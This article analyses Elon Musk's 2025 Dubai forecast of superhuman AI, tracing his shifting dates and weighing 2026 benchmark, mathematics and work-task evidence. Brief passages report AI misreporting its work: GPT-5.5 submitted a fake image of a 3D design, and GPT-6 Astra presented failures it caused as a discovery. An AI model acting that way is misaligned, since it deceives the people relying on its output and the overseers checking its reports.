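# Elon Musk's February 2025 Dubai forecast of AI smarter than all humans

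## What Musk said in Dubai and how well it is documented

On 13 February 2025 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and founder of the AI company xAI, spoke by video link to the World Governments Summit, a yearly gathering of political leaders, officials and business people in Dubai. According to a forecast attributed to that appearance, AI smarter than any human would arrive around 2025 to 2026, and AI smarter than all humans combined around 2029 to 2030. Musk had made similar forecasts before and has made more since. As of December 2026, the first period is nearly over and the second is still years away, so the two predictions need to be judged separately.

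The attribution is weaker than one would expect for a public speech by someone as closely watched as Musk. Several reporters wrote detailed accounts of the session, but the fullest ones contain neither date.

### The session and Musk's interests

The summit ran from 11 to 13 February, according to the World Governments Summit's press release *Elon Musk talks 'tech support' governance as world leaders champion innovation-driven reforms* (2025). Musk appeared on the last day, on giant screens in front of a conference of 6,000 participants, according to The Circuit's *Musk talks digging tunnels and cutting budgets at Dubai summit*. Omar Al Olama, the minister for artificial intelligence of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a vice chair of the summit, interviewed him. Saseendran (2025), in *Elon Musk to headline final day of World Governments Summit in Dubai*, gave the session's title as "Boring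 Cities, AI, and DOGE". "Boring" refers to the Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling firm. DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort Musk was then running for President Trump.

The appearance made news because of Musk's role in DOGE. Gambrell (2025) observed in *Elon Musk calls for the U.S. to 'delete entire agencies'*, an Associated Press (AP) report, that this government role gave Musk's comments more weight than his wealth alone would have. Musk wore a T-shirt reading "Tech Support" and joked about being the White House's technician.

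Musk also had a large business stake in what people believed about AI. xAI, his 2023 start-up competing with OpenAI and Google, was a week or two from releasing its new chatbot, Grok 3. Three days before the session, investors led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which Musk and Sam Altman had co-founded as a non-profit in 2015. Altman turned the offer down and called it a tactic to "slow us down". Gambrell reported that, according to a court filing made on Musk's behalf the day before the session, the bid would lapse if OpenAI gave up its plan to become a for-profit company. The host country was also relevant, because the UAE was investing heavily in AI and Musk used the occasion to announce the Dubai Loop, a 17-kilometre underground transport network that the city and the Boring Company were to explore together.

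An early date for very powerful AI makes a company building it look more valuable, and xAI needed investors. Fortune (2024), covering a similar forecast Musk made in April 2024, remarked that his predictions are often premature, especially when they concern products he is trying to sell, and gave self-driving Teslas as an example. This doesn't show that Musk was insincere in Dubai, but his confidence alone is poor evidence that the dates are right.

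### What Musk did say about AI

Grok 3 took up much of the AI part of the conversation. Musk called it "scary smart", a phrase Bloomberg used in its headline, *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). Bangkok Post's *Musk says his new AI chatbot outperforms all rivals* quotes him as saying that in xAI's own tests so far, the model was "outperforming anything that's been released". A longer version of the Bloomberg story, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, adds that, according to Musk, xAI had trained Grok 3 on synthetic data, which is generated by computers rather than collected from people, and the model could review its mistakes to try to reach a logically consistent answer.

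The longest summary of the session, in Business Today, includes the remark closest to the second half of the forecast. Musk speculated that human intelligence could become a small fraction of all intelligence, and that AI could eventually make 99 percent of decisions. If human intelligence were only a small fraction of the total, AI would have more intelligence than all humans combined, but the summary gives no date for this.

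Musk then turned to robots. As quoted in the same-day Gulf News report, *Elon Musk asks US to 'delete all agencies, mind its own business'* (Saseendran, 2025), he argued roughly that humanoid robots like those Tesla builds, directed by "deep intelligence", can make any product and provide any service. In his account, there is no meaningful limit on the number of robots, so human labour would no longer limit output. "There is really no limit to the economy at that point," Musk said, and wondered whether money would still mean anything. Everyone would have a "universal high-income situation". The argument leaves out limits on energy, land and raw materials. It also assumes an AI capable of directing any kind of work, which is more or less what the first half of the forecast predicts. Saseendran described this future as possibly "just a few years away", a loose paraphrase that is the closest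 the Gulf News account comes to a timetable for advanced AI.

Musk also warned that AI is safe only if its makers train it to seek the truth above all, and criticised Google's Gemini for producing an image of America's Founding Fathers as a racially diverse group. He said an AI designed for "diversity at all costs" might decide that there were too many men in power "and execute them". He also joked that he hoped future AI would be kind to humanity. In these remarks, Musk assumed systems far more powerful than the chatbots of early 2025 but did not say when they would arrive.

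### Where the two dates might come from

The accounts by AP, Bloomberg, Gulf News and Business Today omit the forecast's dates, as does The National's *Elon Musk says America should 'mind its own business'* (2025). The Salina Post (2025), a local news site in Kansas, ran the AP story with a recording of the full interview attached. There seems to be no published transcript, although the World Economic Forum issued an official one for Musk's talk at Davos in January 2026. Without a transcript, there is no reliable wording for the two dates, and no way to tell which question prompted them or what hedges Musk attached to them.

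Press reports of the conversation do not include a forecast that AI would pass every human by 2026, so Musk most likely mentioned the dates in passing or not at all. Most of the reporters had a bigger story to cover, which could explain the omission. Pringle (2025), writing for *Fortune*, led with the plan to delete whole agencies, and the summit's own press release focused on government efficiency. Musk's predictions of superhuman AI were also hardly news by February 2025, so a reporter might have left one out. These explanations are less convincing for Bloomberg, whose story was mainly about AI, and for Business Today, which covered the conversation topic by topic and even reported the speed of a lift in a Pennsylvania mine. Either could easily have included the forecast if Musk had stated it clearly.

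Years quoted from this session may be unreliable, because two newspapers in the same country printed different years in the same Musk quotation. Gulf News quoted him as saying that spending cuts and faster growth could mean "no inflation from 2025 to 2026", while the sentence in The National ends "from 2026 to 2027". The Gulf News years match the first window of the AI forecast. Someone working from rough notes or automatic captions could have attached those years to the wrong subject, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

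A more natural suspicion is that the Dubai forecast was confused with one Musk made in October 2024, also by video, at an investment summit in Riyadh (The National, *'There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad'*, 2024). The two forecasts only partly match. In Riyadh, Musk predicted AI able to do anything a human can do within a year or two, and anything all humans can do together about three years later (Fortune, 2024). The first part gives late 2025 to late 2026, which matches the Dubai window almost to the month, but the second gives late 2028 to late 2029, about a year too early. The wording also differs, because doing anything a human can do is a lower bar than being smarter than any human. The phrases credited to Dubai are closer to Musk's March 2024 post on X, which set the two events four years apart, as the Dubai dates do.

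The Dubai forecast resembles a blend of two earlier statements. It has the wording and date spacing of one and the first time window of the other. Someone may have mixed up the sources, or Musk, who repeats himself often, may equally have restated a familiar view in slightly different words. Only the recording can show which happened, so until someone checks it, the dates are best treated as attributed to Musk in Dubai. The forecast is clearly typical of what he was saying in those months.

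### The two thresholds

The forecast, as it circulates, predicts AI smarter than any single human around 2025 to 2026 and AI smarter than all humans combined around 2029 to 2030. Neither threshold is standard in the field.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though not necessarily better than the best people. A system that could stand in for competent workers in every desk job, including lawyers, programmers and historians, would qualify. Musk has sometimes defined AGI more strictly, as AI smarter than the smartest human, which makes it the same as the first threshold. Under the usual definition, the first threshold is harder to reach than AGI because the system must also outperform the best person.

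Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system slightly better than every human would pass the first threshold without being superintelligent. The second threshold compares the system with all eight billion people together, including their institutions and division of labour. A system could outdo each person individually and still get less done than all of them together. How high this threshold is depends largely on what "combined" means, which the forecast leaves open.

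As attributed, neither threshold comes with a test. Suppose an AI system scores higher than any living person on a broad set of examinations but cannot run a small shop for a month without losing track of its stock. Someone who takes "smarter" to mean reasoning and knowledge will probably call the system smarter than any human, while someone who thinks the word covers everything a capable person does with their mind will not. The word "any" is also ambiguous. Read strictly, it includes the best mathematician alive, the best novelist and the best negotiator, each in their own field, so the claim is false if even one person still outperforms the system in their field. A looser reading compares the system with one whole person at a time. Since no person is the best at everything, the system could beat each of them overall while still losing to a few of them in particular fields.

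The verdict on the forecast can depend on the test used. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that lists AI predictions, marks the March 2024 version as incorrect because 2025 passed without AI surpassing any single human "across the full range of cognitive tasks". That standard is defensible, but its wording comes from the website and does not appear in Musk's post. A defender could propose an easier standard and reach the opposite verdict.

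The forecast does not name a system either. It could refer to a product that anyone can use or to a model that a company uses only internally. The two can be months apart, which may decide whether the forecast comes true, since its window ends with 2026. It is also unclear whether thousands of copies of a model working together count as one AI, or whether a system still counts if a skilled person has to guide it.

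The forecast as repeated also lacks a probability. A forecaster who thinks an event 60 percent likely and one who thinks it 95 percent likely may both say that it "will" happen, but if it doesn't, the second has made a much worse mistake. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, measures the difference by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Higher scores are worse, and a miss at 60 percent scores 0.36, while a miss at 95 percent scores about 0.90. A forecast without a probability can't be graded this way. The March 2024 post said "probably" of both events, and if Musk used a similar hedge in Dubai, it could easily have been lost as people repeated the claim.

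Musk has made more exact predictions than this. In Riyadh he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. In Dubai he said Grok 3 would be released in about two weeks and said what it would beat, so anyone could check those claims within the month. The only firm part of his forecast about AI and humanity is its dates, and he qualified even those with "around", so a defender could still call the first half nearly right if the event came in 2027.

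## The same forecast before and after Dubai

Since early 2024, Musk has dated one or both of the thresholds at least ten times besides Dubai, and most of those forecasts are better documented than the Dubai session. Comparing them shows whether the events have moved closer or further away in his forecasts as time has passed.

### The forecasts from 2017 to 2026

Musk's early dates were much later than the one attributed to Dubai. In 2017, responding to a study that predicted AI would outperform humans at everything by 2060, he said he expected this around 2030 to 2040, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026). By 2022 his date for AGI was 2029. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) describes this as a forecast that "full" AGI would not come until then, though Musk may have meant 2029 as the latest date.

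In the spring of 2024, Musk moved his dates much earlier. In a March post on X, he put the first threshold in 2025 and the second in 2029. In April he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Morris also reports that Musk thought the shortage of AI chips was easing, which could speed up development. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, reprints a longer version of Musk's answer in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). In that version, Musk also said the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed all humans in five years.

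Musk was vaguer in Riyadh that October. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes him as giving a year or two for the first threshold and "probably three years from that point" for the second. The National calculated that the second would come in about 2029.

Seven months after Dubai, Musk said on the All-In podcast that there might be AI "smarter than any single human at anything as soon as next year" (transcript in The Singju Post, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast*, 2025). He began to say that AI would outdo all humans combined within five years, then settled on 2030. Fortune (2025) compared his date for AI smarter than any single human with the forecast of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expected AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027.

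In January 2026 Musk twice gave dates for both milestones. Fortune reported that he said on the podcast Moonshots that AGI would arrive that year and that he was "confident" AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. He was more careful at Davos, where, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said AI smarter than any human "might" exist by the end of the year, and he would say "no later than next year". AI smarter than all of humanity would follow "probably by 2030 or 2031".

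That summer Musk again forecast when AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence. MITSMR Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years* quotes a June reply on X to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, in which Musk wrote that this would probably happen "in 4 or 5 years". In July he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, that it would take "roughly five years", according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

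On 31 August he told Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel, in a reply on X that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He excluded work that requires "shaping atoms". The Free Press Journal, relying on a summary circulating on X, listed legal work, accounting and research among the fields he named, but no specific fields appear in the post as Marcus reproduces it.

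He made his latest dated forecast in September, in reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet had predicted in 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science over the next 10 to 20 years. According to Mehta, Musk called this conservative and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Because Chollet's prediction was about science, Musk may have meant only scientific fields.

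| Date | Occasion | First threshold (any single human) | Second threshold (all humans combined) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Response to a study | 2030 to 2040 | None given | Mehta |
| 2022 | Forecast of "full" AGI | 2029 | None given | Morris |
| March 2024 | Post on X | 2025 | 2029 | Boys Who Cried AI |
| April 2024 | Interview with Nicolai Tangen | Around the end of 2025 | About April 2029 | Marcus |
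| October 2024 | Investment summit, Riyadh | Late 2025 to late 2026 | About 2029 | Quiroz-Gutierrez; The National |
| February 2025 | World Governments Summit, Dubai | Around 2025 to 2026 | Around 2029 to 2030 | Attributed, no transcript |
| September 2025 | All-In podcast | 2026 at the earliest | Around 2030 | The Singju Post |
| January 2026 | Moonshots podcast | 2026 | By 2030 | Fortune |
| January 2026 | Davos | End of 2026, no later than 2027 | 2030 or 2031 | World Economic Forum |
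| June 2026 | Post on X | None given | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 | MITSMR Middle East |
| July 2026 | Interview with *The Economist* | None given | About mid-2031 | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| 31 August 2026 | Post on X | End of 2027, digital work only | None given | Marcus |
| September 2026 | Post on X | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | None given | Mehta |

In the autumn of 2026 Musk began to write as if his forecast had already come true. On 22 November he replied to the science communicator Liv Boeree on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. The sources for this post are weak. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026) is a Free Republic forum post that copies it from the news site The Ticker, and *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) is an entry on the Investment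 Watch Blog.

If Musk meant the post literally, he now thinks AI has passed the first threshold, inside the Dubai window and more than a year before the date he gave in August. But he may not have meant it literally. According to srmanuel, he also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software. The word "superintelligence" had also become looser by then and could mean any AI, including a chatbot. Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in late September telling federal agencies to use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that Musk welcomed the change.

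His other posts from these weeks still place the major events in the future. In October he wrote that a super-persuasive superintelligence would overwhelm many people, perhaps including him. About a week after announcing that superintelligence had arrived, he predicted that AI and robots would eventually outdo people at every activity, according to Life.ru's *Люди уступят машинам* (2026). As reported, he gave no date for either prediction.

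### How far the dates have moved

In April 2024 Musk put the first threshold at the end of 2025, about 21 months away. On 31 August 2026, nearly 29 months later, his estimate was the end of 2027, still 16 months away. The date had moved back 24 months, or about ten months per year.

If a forecast slips twelve months a year, the event always stays equally far off and the forecast never comes true. Musk's first date has slipped at much closer to that rate than to zero. Over 29 months, the predicted wait shortened by only five months, to 16. At that rate, the remaining 16 months would take almost eight years to run out, which would put the event in 2034. Two data points are far too few to forecast from, so this calculation only illustrates how slowly the wait has shortened.

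The second threshold was five years away in Musk's April 2024 forecast and still five years away in July 2026, so the predicted date slipped 27 months, from April 2029 to July 2031. The gap between the two thresholds has changed less than either date, staying at roughly three to four years. Musk seems to think the second event will follow the first by a fixed interval, in which case any delay to the first also delays the second.

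These figures depend on which statements one compares. If the series had stopped at Davos, the first date would have slipped over 21 months by 12 months in his hopeful estimate and 24 months in his outer limit. His June post allowed four or five years for the second threshold, and with four, that date slipped only about 14 months in 26. "Five years" is also a round number, which people tend to repeat without recalculating. This doubt applies less to the outer limit for the first threshold, because Musk named a year each time, 2027 in January 2026 and 2028 by September.

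The wording changed too, so the comparison is rough. The April 2024 forecast was about AI smarter than any one human. The Riyadh wording set a lower bar, except that "anything a human can do" could include physical work. The August 2026 forecast excludes physical work but requires superhuman performance at everything digital, which is a higher bar than being smarter overall. The harder target may therefore account for part of the 24 months. But Musk has not presented the later date as a date for a harder target, and in the posts quoted here he does not mention that an earlier date had passed. Marcus complains that Musk "quietly" pushed the date back.

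At Davos, Musk moved the first threshold from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 or later, a delay of at least a year. In a news report, Mehta nevertheless writes that Musk's timeline "keeps shrinking" and that he brought the date forward again at Davos. The timeline did shrink between 2017 and 2024.

### Why the dates keep moving

Marcus explains this by saying that Musk habitually repeats the same prediction with a later date and benefits from doing so. The best-known case is self-driving cars, which Marcus says Musk has been wildly overoptimistic about for a decade, using phrases like "for sure" and "I am extremely confident". Musk's more recent statements fit this pattern. In September 2025 he said on the All-In podcast that a Tesla would "feel like it is sentient by the end of the year". In January 2026 he told the Davos audience that self-driving was "essentially a solved problem",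 although Tesla's robotaxi service was running in only a few cities and was still due to become widespread by the end of the year. This early claim of success is another reason for caution about his November announcement.

Musk has eventually delivered some of his late projects. Morris notes that Tesla's Cybertruck pickup came out more than two years after the date Musk had given. But Musk had also said SpaceX would fly to Mars by 2024, and by April of that year the tentative date was 2029. If AI resembles the Cybertruck, a two-year delay is an ordinary overrun and the forecast was broadly right. The next date will be no better than the last if AI instead resembles self-driving, and the two cases look the same until the product arrives.

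Musk has had money at stake throughout. When he spoke to Tangen, he was seeking billions from investors for xAI at a valuation of up to $18 billion. By the time of the Riyadh forecast, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, xAI had raised $6 billion at a $24 billion valuation and was reportedly discussing a round at about $40 billion. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Musk expected AI to make up 99 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the coming years. Marcus argues that Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his companies' share prices.

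This is a good reason to discount his dates, but a weaker explanation of why he gives them. In 2017, six years before he founded xAI, Musk already gave a date two or three decades earlier than the study he was responding to. He has also warned for years that AI could be dangerous, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced development. An early date makes a warning more urgent as well as an investment more attractive. In the July interview he called Anthropic, a competitor, "the leader in AI", which he would be unlikely to say if he were only promoting xAI.

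Musk's temperament could explain much of the pattern without any deliberate salesmanship. He has called himself "pathologically optimistic", and he closed his Davos talk by saying it is "better to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong". Optimism and salesmanship both produce dates that are too early, so we can't tell from the dates alone which is the cause. The distinction matters little to someone deciding how far to trust his next forecast.

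Musk's defenders can point out that he did not always predict the event was imminent. His 2017 forecast put it 13 to 23 years away (2030 to 2040), his 2022 forecast about seven (2029), and his April 2024 forecast less than two (2025). The wait shortened much faster than time passed, while AI was improving quickly. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the second and third forecasts. But Musk also founded xAI in that interval, within months of ChatGPT's release, so either better AI or his new commercial interest could explain the earlier date.

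Musk is often said to have told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. If the attribution is right, his predicted date was about 2025 in 2020, 2029 in 2022 and 2025 again in 2024. Those changes would look more like guesses that vary a lot from one interview to the next than a steady response to progress.

Defenders can also say that if AI does pass every human by the end of 2027, Musk will have been off by only two years, far closer than the 2017 study's estimate of 2060. This is a fair defence of his general view that AI would arrive early, but a much weaker defence of his dates, because a 21-month forecast that slips by 24 months has more than doubled the wait. An investor or government that planned around the end of 2025 would have gained nothing from knowing that others had said 2060.

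A forecast that always puts an event the same distance away may still be honest. If a forecaster believes the event has a 5 percent chance of happening each month, the average wait is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20 months, close to what Musk told Tangen. If the event has not happened after 29 months, the average remaining wait is still 20 months, so the expected date has moved back by 29 months. Such a delay would not be very surprising, since the chance of 29 months without the event is 0.95 to the 29th power, or about 23 percent.

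Musk, however, predicted on Moonshots that AI would improve tenfold every year for the foreseeable future. If progress is that fast, the chance of crossing the threshold should rise each month, and more than two years of progress should have shortened the expected wait by much more than five months. Either the threshold was further away in April 2024 than he thought, or capability has not turned into "smarter than any human" as directly as he assumed. An honest forecaster can make either mistake, but he should then have allowed more time than the 16 months he gave in August 2026.

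## Whether AI is now smarter than any single human

The Dubai forecast's window for AI smarter than any single human ends on 31 December 2026. At the end of 2025, AI had fairly clearly not reached that level. The question is harder to judge now, because AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, yet it still fails at a lot of ordinary office work.

### The position at the end of 2025

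The best scholarly case that AI had caught up with people appeared a few weeks after 2025 ended. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

Chen and colleagues looked for increasingly demanding evidence rather than a single decisive test, much as people judge one another's intelligence. Johnson, summarising the argument for the University of California, lists three levels. A system reaches the lowest if it can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several subjects, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary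 scientific breakthroughs. They placed the leading models at the expert level, but argued that general intelligence doesn't require outdoing humans. Even by this favourable assessment, AI fell short of Musk's first threshold.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply, objects that the work it responds to starts by discussing general intelligence and then switches to the term AGI. This matters because most people have general intelligence, but nobody meets the usual definition of AGI.

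AI did much worse on paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves, on 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most of the professionals were freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis, and the median one had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Trained human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it as equally good, or find it better. The agent's score is the share of projects on which its work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

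A single competent freelancer would probably have done better than any of the AI systems that Mazeika and colleagues tested. If the projects were split evenly among the 23 kinds of work, each kind would make up about 4 percent of the total, so someone good at only one kind would have beaten every system. The projects are not split that evenly, but the comparison gives an idea of how far AI was from replacing even one versatile person.

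Musk's critics had tried to get him to bet on his dates, first in 2022, when Marcus proposed a set of tests for AGI and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake. Other experts joined in, and Marcus and Wadhwa made the offer public in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). The writer Kevin Kelly volunteered to host the bet, but there was "not a word from Musk", according to a reprint of the piece, *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI*.

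In April 2024, after Musk had given the end of 2025 as his date, Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong. An investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising this to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus offered another million against Musk's new date in August 2026 and says that Musk answered neither time. None of these offers became a bet. Marcus's verdict on the 2025 date is "Didn't come true", and the freelance results support him.

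### What AI achieved in 2026

The biggest change was in mathematics. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's AI, Claude, had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line. Claude did raise the share of these points proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he found with Claude. The proof is correct, and a computer can check every step.

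In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared this to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

OpenAI then posted 722 manuscripts in October with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A success rate of about 9 percent is remarkable for research problems, and no mathematician has ever made progress on so many in so many areas. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

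These results also weaken the objection that AI only does what people set it to do. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios that Claude's earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis showed it was "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", rather than just solving problems people give it (*AI is changing math*, 2026).

AI has also gained a great deal of academic knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, and when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model got 8 percent right. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 74.2 percent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The first score was low partly because Phan and colleagues had kept only questions that leading models got wrong. Still, no scholar could answer three quarters of such an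 exam, because hardly anyone is an expert in even two or three of its subjects. The exam does favour AI in one respect, because its questions have short, definite answers, which problems at work rarely have.

Persuasion is a more surprising strength because it depends on reading other people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

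OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out how to succeed in it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that "Greg says AGI is here", apparently meaning OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the ARC Prize team does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, according to MindStudio, a software company.

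### Where people are still ahead

AI has also become much better at freelance work, but it still fails most of the projects it is tested on. The best score on the Remote Labor Index had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, and in November Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. Part of the rise came from better agent setups and bigger budgets. In the July tests, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending the work back for corrections. The leading model could spend up to $150 per project, three times its rivals' limit.

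A score of 41.3 percent still means clients would have rejected nearly three projects in five. AI is also bad at recognising such failures. In July, the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark, tried using AI evaluators, which overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. That model had submitted a fake picture of a 3D design, and the only way to spot the fake was to open the design itself.

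The research group Epoch AI ran a similar experiment on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

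One basic mistake was that GPT-6 Astra, in a pilot experiment, set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. AI did better at making basic charts. Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch now partly automates this step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, none of the six met the employee standard. This is perhaps the strongest evidence against the forecast, because the models were compared with a competent employee, not with the best person in the world.

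Marcus's main complaint is that AI still invents facts, which smart people can usually avoid. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, disagrees. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he writes that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts and have more to do with taste and judgment.

In one test, Mollick had the model recreate a hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick found no major errors in the result, which he thinks would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game. The model identified neither problem until Mollick pointed it out. These are one person's impressions, but they fit Epoch's finding that AI does worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. Mollick concludes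 that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, a much lower standard than being smarter than any human.

At the end of 2024, Marcus also set ten challenges for AI with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Ordinary people could complete some of them, but only exceptional people could complete the others. In September 2026 Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. He was assessing a dispute in which he had taken a side, and he made the count before the Riemann proof and Fable 5.2.

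AI now looks much closer to passing at least one of his earlier tests. In 2022 he and Wadhwa asked for AI that could translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Fable 5.2 did this in 30 hours for the famously long and difficult proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though that is only one proof and the test covers all of them.

AI lags most at physical work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use is close to even 1 percent as productive as a human. This matters a lot for Musk's vision of unlimited robot labour, but much less for the first threshold. A physicist who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent, and a forecast about AI being "smarter" shouldn't fail because robots are clumsy. Failure at physical work counts against the forecast only to the extent that the work takes thought, as when a plumber works out where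 a leak is coming from.

### Whether a team or a guided proof counts

Some of the most impressive results came from many AI agents working together. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them worked throughout, that makes 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. A sceptic can fairly object that this compares an organisation with an individual.

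On the other hand, the agents ran on a single model, and AI's ability to work as thousands of copies is an advantage over people. Ruling out teams would also rule out many ordinary uses of AI. For example, the freelance agents in July had a second agent checking their work, and Fable 5.2 used several critics and fact-checkers for Mollick's course. It seems more sensible to count a team as one AI if it works from a single request and no person has to coordinate it. Its results would be good evidence about the whole system, but not about how clever each copy is.

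Human guidance is a more serious problem for the forecast. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis until, in words Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude still deserves some credit, just as a doctoral student gets credit for a supervised thesis. But the proof shows that an expert mathematician working with Claude can do what no mathematician had managed alone, not that Claude could have done it without the expert. If the guidance was essential, Alpöge contributed something that Claude lacked.

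A similar doubt applies to Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this, according to Scientific American. Most of the less famous results from October needed only one prompt, so they are better evidence of what AI can do by itself, although people still chose the problems.

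### Three readings of "smarter than any human"

"Smarter than any human" could mean that AI's abilities are broad enough to beat each individual overall. AI probably meets this standard now. A score of 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index corresponds very roughly to mastering nine or ten of its 23 kinds of work. Nobody who had mastered that many could also get three quarters of Humanity's Last Exam right and make progress on hundreds of research problems in mathematics.

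The best objection comes from Epoch's experiments, where an ordinary employee does the job properly and the best AI does not. Someone who cares more about reliability than range could reasonably decline to call AI smarter. But this reading of the forecast is about range, and the same employee would fall far behind AI on almost everything outside the job. If this reading is right, the forecast came true in 2026, within the Dubai window but after the end-of-2025 date Musk gave in April 2024.

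A weaker reading requires AI to beat the best person only in some fields. AI clearly does so in parts of mathematics, even without the guided proofs, and very likely in persuasion. But Deep Blue did so in chess in 1997. On this reading, the forecast had already been true for 28 years when Musk reportedly made it, so he can't have meant this.

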